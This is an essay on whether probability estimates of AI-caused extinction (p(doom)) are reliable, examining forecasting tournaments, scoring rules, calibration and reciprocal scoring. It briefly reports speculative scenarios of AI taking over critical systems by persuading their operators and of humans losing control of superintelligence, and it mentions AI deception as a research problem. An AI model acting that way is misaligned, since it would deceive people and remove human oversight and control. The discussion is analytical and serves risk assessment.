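Even the asteroid figure covers only the natural hazard. As titotal points out, nobody can reliably estimate the chance that humans would deflect an asteroid. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that an asteroid estimate is still meaningful without human action, and that climate scientists can compare policies with business as usual. AI has no such baseline, the reader argued, because companies already make their systems more controllable as part of making a product that people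 will buy. This argument rules out a neutral figure for "the risk if nobody does anything about it". The reader's conclusion that probabilities are useless for AI risk goes too far, because a forecaster can state which policies she assumes.

For AI, Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing closer to a theory than a set of calculations that assume AGI will need about as much computation as a human brain, and then assume a figure for the brain. They consider both assumptions far weaker than those in the asteroid calculation. Even if both were right, they would only help estimate when AGI will arrive, and would leave open whether humans would lose control of it. This part of their argument holds up well, because although there are serious arguments about how an AI system might come to resist control, nobody has a theory that turns those arguments into a rate.

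### Judgement

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who gives a subjective probability still needs a record or a theory to base it on, but doesn't have to explain which one she used. They looked at the reasons that participants in the 2022 tournament on existential risks wrote down. In one, AI takes over critical systems by persuading the people who run them. In another, it cools the planet because computers run faster in the cold, and kills everyone by accident. In a more optimistic one, it goes to space to look for resources. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge in it that would make a forecaster's hunch more credible than a reader's.

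A forecaster could cite a good track record as a reason to trust their estimate. Critics reply that AI extinction is too unlike the events on which forecasters have built their records, and that scoring rules barely penalize overestimating the probability of very rare events.

Some of titotal's eight reasons explain why the guesses vary so widely. If you guess the population of Tanzania, you know it is more than ten thousand and less than a few billion, which limits how wrong you can be. A probability of extinction has no such lower limit. In one survey, AI experts' answers for the next five years ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 billion.

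People also wrongly treat ignorance as a reason to avoid low probabilities. In titotal's example, Ed knows little about volcanoes and is asked for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano has a major eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks 1% would be overconfident, so he says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modest-sounding answer is about 700 times too high. An error like Ed's can spread through a group if a prominent thinker puts 5% in a report, because others start from that number and it eventually becomes the moderate position.

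The Forecasting Research Institute's "1 in X" experiment suggests that some of these estimates are very unstable. titotal reports that the public's median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

### Probabilities for events that happen once

Some critics reject any probability for an event that cannot be repeated. The blogger Scott Alexander defends such probabilities in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. If experts conclude that humans are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050, he argues, they need some way to tell people, and "5%" is clearer than "very unlikely", which would also describe reaching Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then.

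Alexander's best evidence is Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. Suppose they give a 17% chance that a president will be impeached. Events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, other good forecasters tend to arrive at similar numbers, and an oil trader who used their figure would do better than one who picked a figure at random. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event. He says anyone with a metaphysical objection can call it a "shmrobability" and treat it exactly like a probability. He then puts his own "shmrobability" that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 at 20%.

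That last step goes beyond the evidence. People could check the properties that gave the 17% its status, but nobody has checked them for the 20%. Good forecasters do not even agree on it. Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than probabilities about impeachment, but he still thinks a number is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

He also argues that someone who knew nothing at all about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. If that seems absurd, it is because you do know things, such as that most technologies don't destroy the world. But the 50% comes from dividing the possibilities into two. If you divide them into three (everyone dies, civilization collapses but some people survive, or neither happens), someone equally ignorant would give extinction a probability of one third.

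Alexander agrees with Le Cam that a probability of one half can come from full knowledge or from none, but he doesn't see this as a problem because people can ask how much evidence is behind a number. When someone says that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, Alexander takes the figure as a pointer to Bengio's arguments, much as "climatologists believe global warming is real" points to theirs. But climatologists agree with one another, while Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared computer science's highest prize, do not. LeCun considers AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, according to Axios. A listener who has heard both views still has to read the arguments.

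Narayanan and Kapoor cite Alexander's essay and say they largely agree with it. They accept probabilities for unique events in principle, and they don't object to forecasting AI risk as an academic exercise or to help a company make private decisions. But they argue that the existing estimates are too poorly supported to be used for public policy.

They are harsher about surveys of researchers, which they think policymakers should ignore. Whether a survey should be ignored depends on what it is used to show. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the 2024 round of the AI Impacts survey, in which more than half of 1,580 researchers gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. He wants to show that AI companies did not invent the worry to raise their share prices. The survey is good evidence for that, because it measured what respondents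 believe and most of them were academics, but it would be poor evidence that the risk is in fact 10%.

### Numbers as a way to communicate

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, warned that month of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). One reader will take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 40%. Hubinger's "greater than 10 percent" leaves less room for misunderstanding. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus made this point in a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, and added that the two rely on vague quantities themselves. They want policies that suit "a range of possible estimates" but don't give the range.

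A number removes only some of the vagueness. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear a risk that they would never accept from a plane or a drug. The same article quotes Christiano, who expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better methods of alignment. His statement contains no probability, but it may be more useful to a policymaker because it specifies what would have to change.

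The product manager also argues that numbers help people reason together. In the example given, one person puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI's help shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person had given that a 1% chance, so they are shocked and raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The second had given it an 80% chance, so they move only to 10.2%. Comparing their reactions shows where their views of the world differ.

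The example happens to contain a mistake, and the numbers make it possible to catch. "The attack happens and doom follows" cannot be more likely than doom. Your estimate after the attack can therefore be at most your original estimate divided by the chance you gave the attack:

0.000001 / 0.01 = 0.0001

If you put the probability of catastrophe at one in a million and the probability of the attack at 1%, then seeing the attack can raise your probability of catastrophe to at most one in ten thousand. If it would raise it to one in a thousand, you did not believe both of your original numbers. Nobody could have noticed this inconsistency if you had said "negligible" before the attack and "small" after it. My numbers pass the same test, but that shows only that they are consistent with each other.

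The other benefit is accountability. On 15 December 2021, Metaculus users collectively gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The figure rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Two days before the jump to 70%, Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". So a forecast can be useful without an obvious reference class, although in this case events settled the question within weeks.

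For AI, the product manager suggests tracking who is right about nearer developments. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour forecasts of milestones, if the milestones are meaningful. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but only because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought was of very little use to policymakers. A good record on such questions shows that a forecaster understands how fast AI is improving, but it is weak evidence about whether humans could control a system much more capable than themselves.

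### Unknowable does not mean low

An AI safety researcher objected that Narayanan and Kapoor treat "unknowable" as if it meant "very low". He asked why they recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible" without adding "even if the risk is high". The objection is sound, because evidence that can't support an estimate of 10% can't support one of 0.01% either. In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless tell governments to reject restrictions on AI development, and say that such restrictions would probably increase existential risk. That claim compares the risk under two policies, so it needs evidence just as p(doom) does.

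He also noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss only the reasons why estimates might be too high: people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, a high p(doom) can signal commitment to the cause in AI safety circles, and people who worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. They defend the omission in a footnote, saying that they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive and that the burden of proof is on those who use high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. They add that low estimates will deserve the same scrutiny if anyone uses them to argue for restrictive policies.

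This rule is reasonable for deciding who has to justify a law, but not for estimating how large a risk is. Someone who corrects only the errors that push an estimate up will end with an estimate that is too low. The list in titotal includes errors in both directions. Films about killer robots may make disaster seem more likely, while avoiding frightening information or assuming that the future will resemble the present may make it seem less likely. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

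Wide disagreement about a risk doesn't make it safe to ignore. Rowe and Beard cite an estimate, with 90% confidence, that the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia is between 0.001% and 7%. Rowe and Beard think the high upper end is a reason to pay more attention, though officials may conclude from such a wide range that too little is known to act on. That reasoning for paying more attention needs some care when applied to AI, because the upper end of the range is often one more person's guess.

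They also point out that not every use of a probability requires accuracy. A cost-benefit calculation does, but an official deciding which of two dangers to study first only needs to know which is more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI risk forecasts are useless for policy is therefore too broad.

The researcher's remaining complaint was that Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed the possibility of arguing directly about how advanced AI would behave. They took up that argument the following April in *AI as Normal Technology*, which contends that a system that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones. The paper regards deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can work on. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*, disputes six of the paper's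 theses, including the claim that humans can keep the risk down by controlling AI systems even if those systems have the wrong goals. Evidence can bear on that dispute even if neither side states a p(doom).

*AI as Normal Technology* also calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. It compares this risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and more measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because no amount of observation now will reveal whether the war happens.

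The word "speculative" is misleading, since the 2% was speculative in this sense and also very well supported. But the comparison does show a change in Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis. In 2024 they wrote that little evidence could change anyone's beliefs about AI risk, and a year later they expected research to clarify whether the assumptions behind the fear are true. They recommend that governments fund that research.

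### Reasons that a government can give

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This objection would hold even if a forecaster happened to be right. A government that bans open models, which anyone can download and modify, takes something from the people who use them and owes them reasons. A forecaster's estimate of 10% doesn't, by itself, give them any reasoning to examine.

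The demand for an explanation is hard to fault, but if reasonable disagreement were enough to veto a policy, it would rule out many safety rules. Doing nothing also imposes a risk on people who have not agreed to it and may reasonably think it is large. The burden of proof does not always fall on those who want restrictions. For example, a drug company has to show that its product is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a drug trial produces results that people can count, whereas nobody can run a trial for extinction.

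The principle also allows restrictions on other grounds. A government could cite a model's behavior in safety tests and explain why it finds that behavior worrying, without giving a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the Center for AI Safety's short public statement on extinction risk, which gives no probability, but they call it "admirably blunt".

In their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) remain suspicious of forecasts but make the policy case more carefully. They warn policymakers against "the false comfort of prediction" and recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks and recover from them. *AI as Normal Technology* had already called for policies that do no harm if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. This partly answers the complaint about high risks. However, one of the paper's own recommendations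 could do harm if its assumptions are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to cautiously encourage open models, though they concede that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They also want governments to be ready to change course, but governments can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they replaced the all-or-nothing principle with a sliding scale. A measure counts as more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. Voluntary tests before a model's release rank low on the scale, and they call export controls on chips a modest step. Licensing models would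 need a much stronger case.

*AI as Normal Technology* asks anyone who favours such measures to say in advance where they would stop. One could ask, in turn, what would change the paper's own advice. It names things to watch, such as how quickly people adopt AI for consequential tasks and whether attackers gain an advantage over defenders, but it sets no level at which either should change the policy.

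## How forecasters are scored and what their scores show

A forecaster with no theory of how AI would cause a catastrophe, and no record of similar catastrophes to draw on, can still point to her past forecasts. How much weight they deserve depends on how they were scored and how closely the old questions resemble the new one.

### Two scoring rules

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical forecaster who gives a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the presidency of Syria by the end of 2017. Her score is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if he loses it and (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 if he keeps it. Assad remained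 president until December 2024, so an actual forecast of 60% would have scored 0.36.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. She gave 40% to Assad staying, so her score is ln 0.4, or −0.92. A perfect score is again 0, but all other scores are negative, so higher is better.

Both rules are "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. If she believes 60% and says 60%, her expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen it to 0.33, and hedging to 50% would worsen it to 0.25.

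The two rules differ most when a forecaster thinks an event very unlikely.

| Forecast | Brier score if it doesn't happen | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't happen | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.3 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | almost 0 | almost 1 | −0.000001 | −13.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

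If the event happens, a forecaster who said one in a million gets nearly the same Brier score as one who said 1%, but three times the log penalty. A forecaster who said zero gets an infinite log penalty, which no number of good forecasts can offset. Usually the event doesn't happen, and then forecasts of 1% and one in a million get almost the same score under either rule.

### Reading a calibration table

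To check calibration, you group a person's forecasts by the probability she gave and count how many of the events happened. Here is an invented record of 200 forecasts:

| Probability given | Forecasts | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0 | 0% |
| 10% | 60 | 7 | 12% |
| 30% | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 20 | 15 | 75% |

This forecaster does well at 10% and 30% but seems overconfident when she thinks an event is likely. At 90%, 18 of the 20 events should have happened. A calibrated forecaster would see 15 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so bad luck is a possible but weak explanation.

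The 1% row provides almost no evidence about how accurate her 1% forecasts were. If each event had a 1% chance, as she forecast, there was a 67% chance that none of the 40 would happen. If each had a 5% chance, there was still a 13% chance that none would happen, and if each had a one-in-a-million chance, it was practically certain that none would. The same row could come from a good forecaster, one who understates small risks fivefold, or one who overstates them ten-thousandfold.

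Forecasters who are well calibrated on ordinary questions may still be unreliable on extreme events, so their calibration on those events needs a separate check. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024), which uses weather as its main example, proves that the usual definitions of calibration don't in general guarantee reliability at the extremes.

Calibration is also different from skill. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.21. A forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones would get a lower score, which is better.

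### What rounding costs

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the plan had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took that to mean the odds were good. Foreign policy analysts have often preferred such phrases because they think world politics is too complex for percentages to mean much. Friedman and colleagues tested that view by making numerical forecasts vaguer and checking whether they became less accurate.

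Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 yes-or-no questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into bands, moved each forecast to the middle of its band, and recalculated the Brier scores. With three bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. People often updated their forecasts on the same question, so the researchers compared average scores on the 380 questions instead of treating each forecast as an independent test.

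| Rounding | Average rise in Brier score, all forecasters | Average rise, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Two bands, as in "we judge that" | 31.4% | 562% |
| Three bands: low, medium and high confidence | 11.8% | 236% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Seven unequal bands, from 2015 US intelligence guidelines | 0.7% | 6.1% |

Rounding made the forecasts worse in every case, so the extra detail contained information. But the huge percentage losses for superforecasters can mislead, because their scores were often so close to zero that a small absolute loss was a large relative one. If an event given a 1% chance doesn't happen, rounding that forecast up to 7.1%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, makes the Brier score 51 times as high but raises it by only 0.005. Superforecasters' median losses were much smaller, from 142% with two bands down to 1.7% with the official seven.

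The study doesn't support giving probabilities to decimal places. Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many probability bands each person could use before finer ones stopped measurably improving the score. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 bands, each about nine percentage points wide. Robins's p(doom) of 17.42% implies a scale with 10,000 steps.

The results are also mixed for probabilities near 0 or 100%. Rounding these forecasts into seven bands made the median score 32% worse for superforecasters. For forecasters as a whole, it improved the median Brier score by 0.5% and the median log score by 7.5%, which suggests that many were overconfident. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events such as mass atrocities, but his figures support this for superforecasters and not for the typical forecaster.

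Forecasts in the study by Friedman and colleagues were made an average of 76 days before their questions closed, so the results provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2100. The study also can't show whether anyone can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk, because Friedman and colleagues had to replace every 0% forecast with 1% to avoid infinite penalties under the log score.

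### Whether a track record can expose exaggerated small risks

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues mathematically that nobody could detect a forecaster's habit of exaggerating small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who forecast different sets of events. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor say that for F to have a 95% chance of a better average score than G, it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score and a trillion with the Brier score.

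To check this, write ε for G's floor of 0.01. On an event whose true probability p is below ε, F's expected lead in log score is:

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

On the other 99% of events F and G give the same number, so the lead is zero. Averaging over all events gives a lead of about ε²/4, or 0.000025 per event. Luck has a far larger effect, since the variance of a single log score is 1/4. If each forecaster answers N events, the difference between their average scores has a variance of 0.5/N. For F to have a 95% chance of finishing ahead, the expected lead has to be 1.645 standard deviations, which gives:

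N = 1.645² × 0.5 / 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor got a hundred million because they kept only the powers of ε and dropped the constants. With the constants included, their setup gives a number about twenty times larger, which makes G that much harder to catch.

But the setup is strange, because forecasting tournaments give everyone the same questions. F and G then have the same luck on the 99% of events where they agree, and it cancels out. What remains is the variance of the difference between their scores on each event, which happens to be about ε²/4 as well. The calculation becomes:

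N = 1.645² / 0.000025 ≈ 108,000

Almost all of these events are still useless, because F and G agree about them. An organizer who asked only about events with true probabilities below 1% would need about 1,080 events. She could find them without knowing the true probabilities by choosing the events on which F and G disagree.

| Comparison | Events needed, log score | Events needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
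| Different events, Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Different events, constants kept | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| Same events | 108,000 | 81,000 |
| Same events, all with true probabilities under 1% | 1,080 | 810 |

The figures in the last two rows are slightly optimistic because they were calculated as if the scores followed a bell curve. When only a few events happen, the real distribution is lopsided, so the 1,080 should be nearer 1,400.

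G also exaggerates very mildly. On the events where she is wrong, the true probability averages 0.5%, so she is typically off by a factor of two. Narayanan and Kapoor worry about a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million, and that forecaster is much easier to catch. Suppose such a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. The probability of that would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, if the forecasts were right, and nearly 100% if the true probabilities were one in a million. This result would be fairly strong evidence against the forecaster, and a tournament could ask about 300 events in a year.

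But you would have to look at her low forecasts separately to detect the exaggeration. Over the 300 events, her total log score would be only 3 points worse than that of a forecaster who said one in a million each time. She could make up that difference on one ordinary question by giving 95% to an event that happened when her rival gave it 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that an overall score can hide a habit of exaggerating small risks, but they go too far in calling the habit "simply empirically undetectable".

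It is hard to tell close competitors apart on an ordinary leaderboard, even when they answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI forecasting bots on Metaculus. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points, which was too large a gap to explain by luck.

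Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an unsure forecaster will sensibly choose the higher end of her range, because the log score gives an infinite penalty for forecasting zero for something that happens. Suppose she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. Her best expected score comes from reporting the average, which is about 0.5%. This is near the top of her range but doesn't exaggerate the risk, because if she faced 1,000 such risks, half of each kind, about five of them, or 0.5%, would come true. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the rules favour the mean of a forecaster's range and suggest that her "true belief" may be closer to the median.

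#### What 300 events can't show

If 300 events are each given a 1% chance and none happens, that is evidence that 1% was too high, but not that 0.1% would be. If the true chance were 0.1% each, there would be a 74% chance that none happened. Ruling out 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 events with no occurrences, and ruling out 0.01% would take about 30,000. The events also have to be independent, so 300 questions about whether the same data centre will burn down this year count as only one.

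More importantly, the events have to resemble the one at issue. A tournament with questions about coups, large earthquakes and the sudden deaths of heads of state could show who exaggerates small risks of that kind. The habit may extend to other risks, in which case a forecaster who gives a 1% chance to each of hundreds of coups that never happen deserves some suspicion when she gives 1% to human extinction. But she may know a lot about AI and nothing about coups. The reverse is just as likely, so a perfect record on earthquakes doesn't show that a forecaster understands how a superintelligent system would behave.

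Some rare events involving AI happen often enough for forecasts of them to be checked. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) predicts how often users' queries will be especially likely to draw a harmful output from a model, based on small tests in which no query was that likely to do so. When the predictions were checked against a much larger set of queries, their average error was about 0.8 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for a standard alternative. A company can use such forecasts to decide whether a model is ready for release, but they don't cover what happens in the world after a harmful output appears.

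### Track records on AI

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament on existential risks had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that participants gave four AI results. Three were language models' scores on tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY), and the fourth was gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

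| What happened | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH result | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU result | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY result | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. If you multiply the probabilities in each column, the four results together are about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. That would strongly favor the experts if the results were independent, but they aren't. A general surge in AI would push up all four, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four.

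Yet the two groups were about equally accurate overall, because the experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields had expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

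The participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individually they didn't beat two very simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a good deal, although even the median didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews forecasts about the previous 18 months, including Todd's own. In August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94% by September. He gave a 7% chance to AI solving a famous open problem of the Millennium Prize class by December 2027, and OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a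 solution was about 2054. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd has some successes too. Most forecasters thought that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people three hours, and models reached that level in April. Todd had forecast six hours, which looks about right. He also agreed with most forecasters that AI wouldn't yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth. His median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high.

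Todd's conclusion that almost everyone underestimated the speed of AI progress seems well supported, but counting the misses overstates the evidence. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up in AI would last, so he put many of his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued, so he was wrong in the same direction several times for the same reason. He also judges the heads of AI companies leniently, calling them only a little too optimistic. By his own rule of thumb, what they promised in six months took six to 18 months, up to three times as long as they said.

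The forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* did better. These 421 people, mostly early in their careers and mostly expecting human-level AI soon, made their predictions around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost exactly right on a test of machine-learning research and a little too high on one of software engineering. But they forecast revenue of $16 billion for three leading companies, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress in 2025 was slower than their own scenario had predicted.

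Forecasters have not obviously learned from these misses. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in the summer of 2026 the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year. A single miss proves little, but Alexander calls AI an anomaly because forecasters who do well on other subjects have underestimated it every year.

### From capabilities to catastrophe

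A p(doom) can be split into the chance that someone builds an AI system powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and the chance of catastrophe if they do. A forecaster's good record on AI capabilities or revenue is relevant mostly to the first.

One sceptic might put the risk of extinction at 0.4% because he gives powerful AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and thinks it would cause extinction 0.8% of the time. If Todd's review persuaded him that powerful AI was almost certain to arrive, his estimate would double to about 0.8%, and he'd still be a sceptic. Another sceptic might also say 0.4%, but because she gives powerful AI a 1% chance of arriving and thinks extinction would follow 40% of the time. The same evidence could raise her estimate to nearly 40%. So how much the superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks undermines their low estimates of extinction depends on whether they mainly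 doubt that powerful AI will arrive or that it would cause extinction.

Faster progress might also make disaster more likely once the system exists, because there would be less time to make it safe. That may be partly why the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave catastrophe a higher probability under rapid progress than under slow.

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The most accurate participants were neither especially worried nor especially relaxed. This is weak evidence, since there were only 38 questions and many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The result also reflects the choice of questions, because if worried and relaxed people expect the same thing by 2025, nothing that happens by then can show which of them is right. Epoch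 AI's survey has a similar limitation. Three-quarters of its respondents gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, but their good benchmark forecasts don't show that they are right about this, because a relaxed person could have made the same forecasts. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 also scored about the same as people who expected it later.

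The survey did include a few questions closer to the dangers. Respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for its models in several areas during 2025. The median was 60% for cyberattacks, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, which average 0.26. The people who had forecast FrontierMath to within a percentage point therefore did about the same on these questions as if they had said 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, and a company raising its risk rating is very different from a catastrophe happening.

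### Reciprocal scoring

If a forecast of human extinction comes true, no one will be left to score it, and most people who make forecasts for 2100 will die before those forecasts can be scored. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose paying forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records and divides them into separate groups. Each person predicts the other group's median forecast and earns more the closer she gets. If she expects the others to work hard and get near the truth, her best strategy is to work hard and report what she finds.

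Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on an answer that takes less work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who have to say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if all three agree. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. If two of them say zero, the third's best answer is also zero, so all three could agree on it without doing any work. They could also all settle on 100 million after a quick search. To rule out both outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know it, and that everyone who works hard will arrive at the same answer, so that only 500 million can win.

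The last assumption fits extinction from AI badly, because the superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament worked hard and did not converge. The mathematical model behind the method also assumes that each forecaster's information is centred on the truth, with errors that cancel out. If everyone shares an error, a forecaster who notices and corrects it loses money, because she is trying to match people who haven't corrected it. Karger and colleagues answer that forecasters with strong records won't expect one another to be biased. For AI, that again depends on whether skill at predicting elections or pandemics carries over.

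They have practical answers to some other problems. A forecaster might ignore something that only she knows, since the other group can't take it into account, but such private knowledge is rare in large teams. If each member of a team of 50 has a 10% chance of finding a useful article, the whole team has a 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, chance of missing it. To discourage laziness, organizers can require everyone to contribute to team discussions. They can also keep the teams' membership secret so that friends don't coordinate their answers.

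Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 with 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices about four weeks ahead. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the most accurate forecasters, another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that the prizes would be awarded by lottery. On a scale where lower is better, the median error was −0.53 for the group offered prizes for accuracy, −0.52 for the group offered prizes for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group.

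Predicting other people's forecasts worked about as well as predicting the outcomes themselves, at least for a single best guess. When Karger and colleagues scored the full range of each person's answers, from the 5% point to the 95% point, the reciprocal group did somewhat worse (−0.51 against −0.61, p = 0.03). Unlike two groups predicting each other's views on extinction, the reciprocal group had a target tied to real outcomes, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes.

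In another study, superforecasters predicted one another's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from Covid. They converged on a ranking that Karger and colleagues consider sensible in hindsight, though nobody can observe what would have happened under the policies that the government didn't choose. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is trying to avoid this problem by having AI forecasters make predictions about *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. This lets them check causal forecasts, but only forecasts about a game.

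Narayanan and Kapoor raise a problem that gets worse with time, because the 2022 tournament's medians are now public. Anyone who has to guess what other forecasters will say about extinction can start from 0.38% or 3% and adjust a little, so future groups might agree more closely without having learned anything. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that reciprocal scoring would be worth using even if the gains were modest and limited to forecasts one to five years ahead. Most published estimates of extinction risk extend well beyond that range, to 2100.

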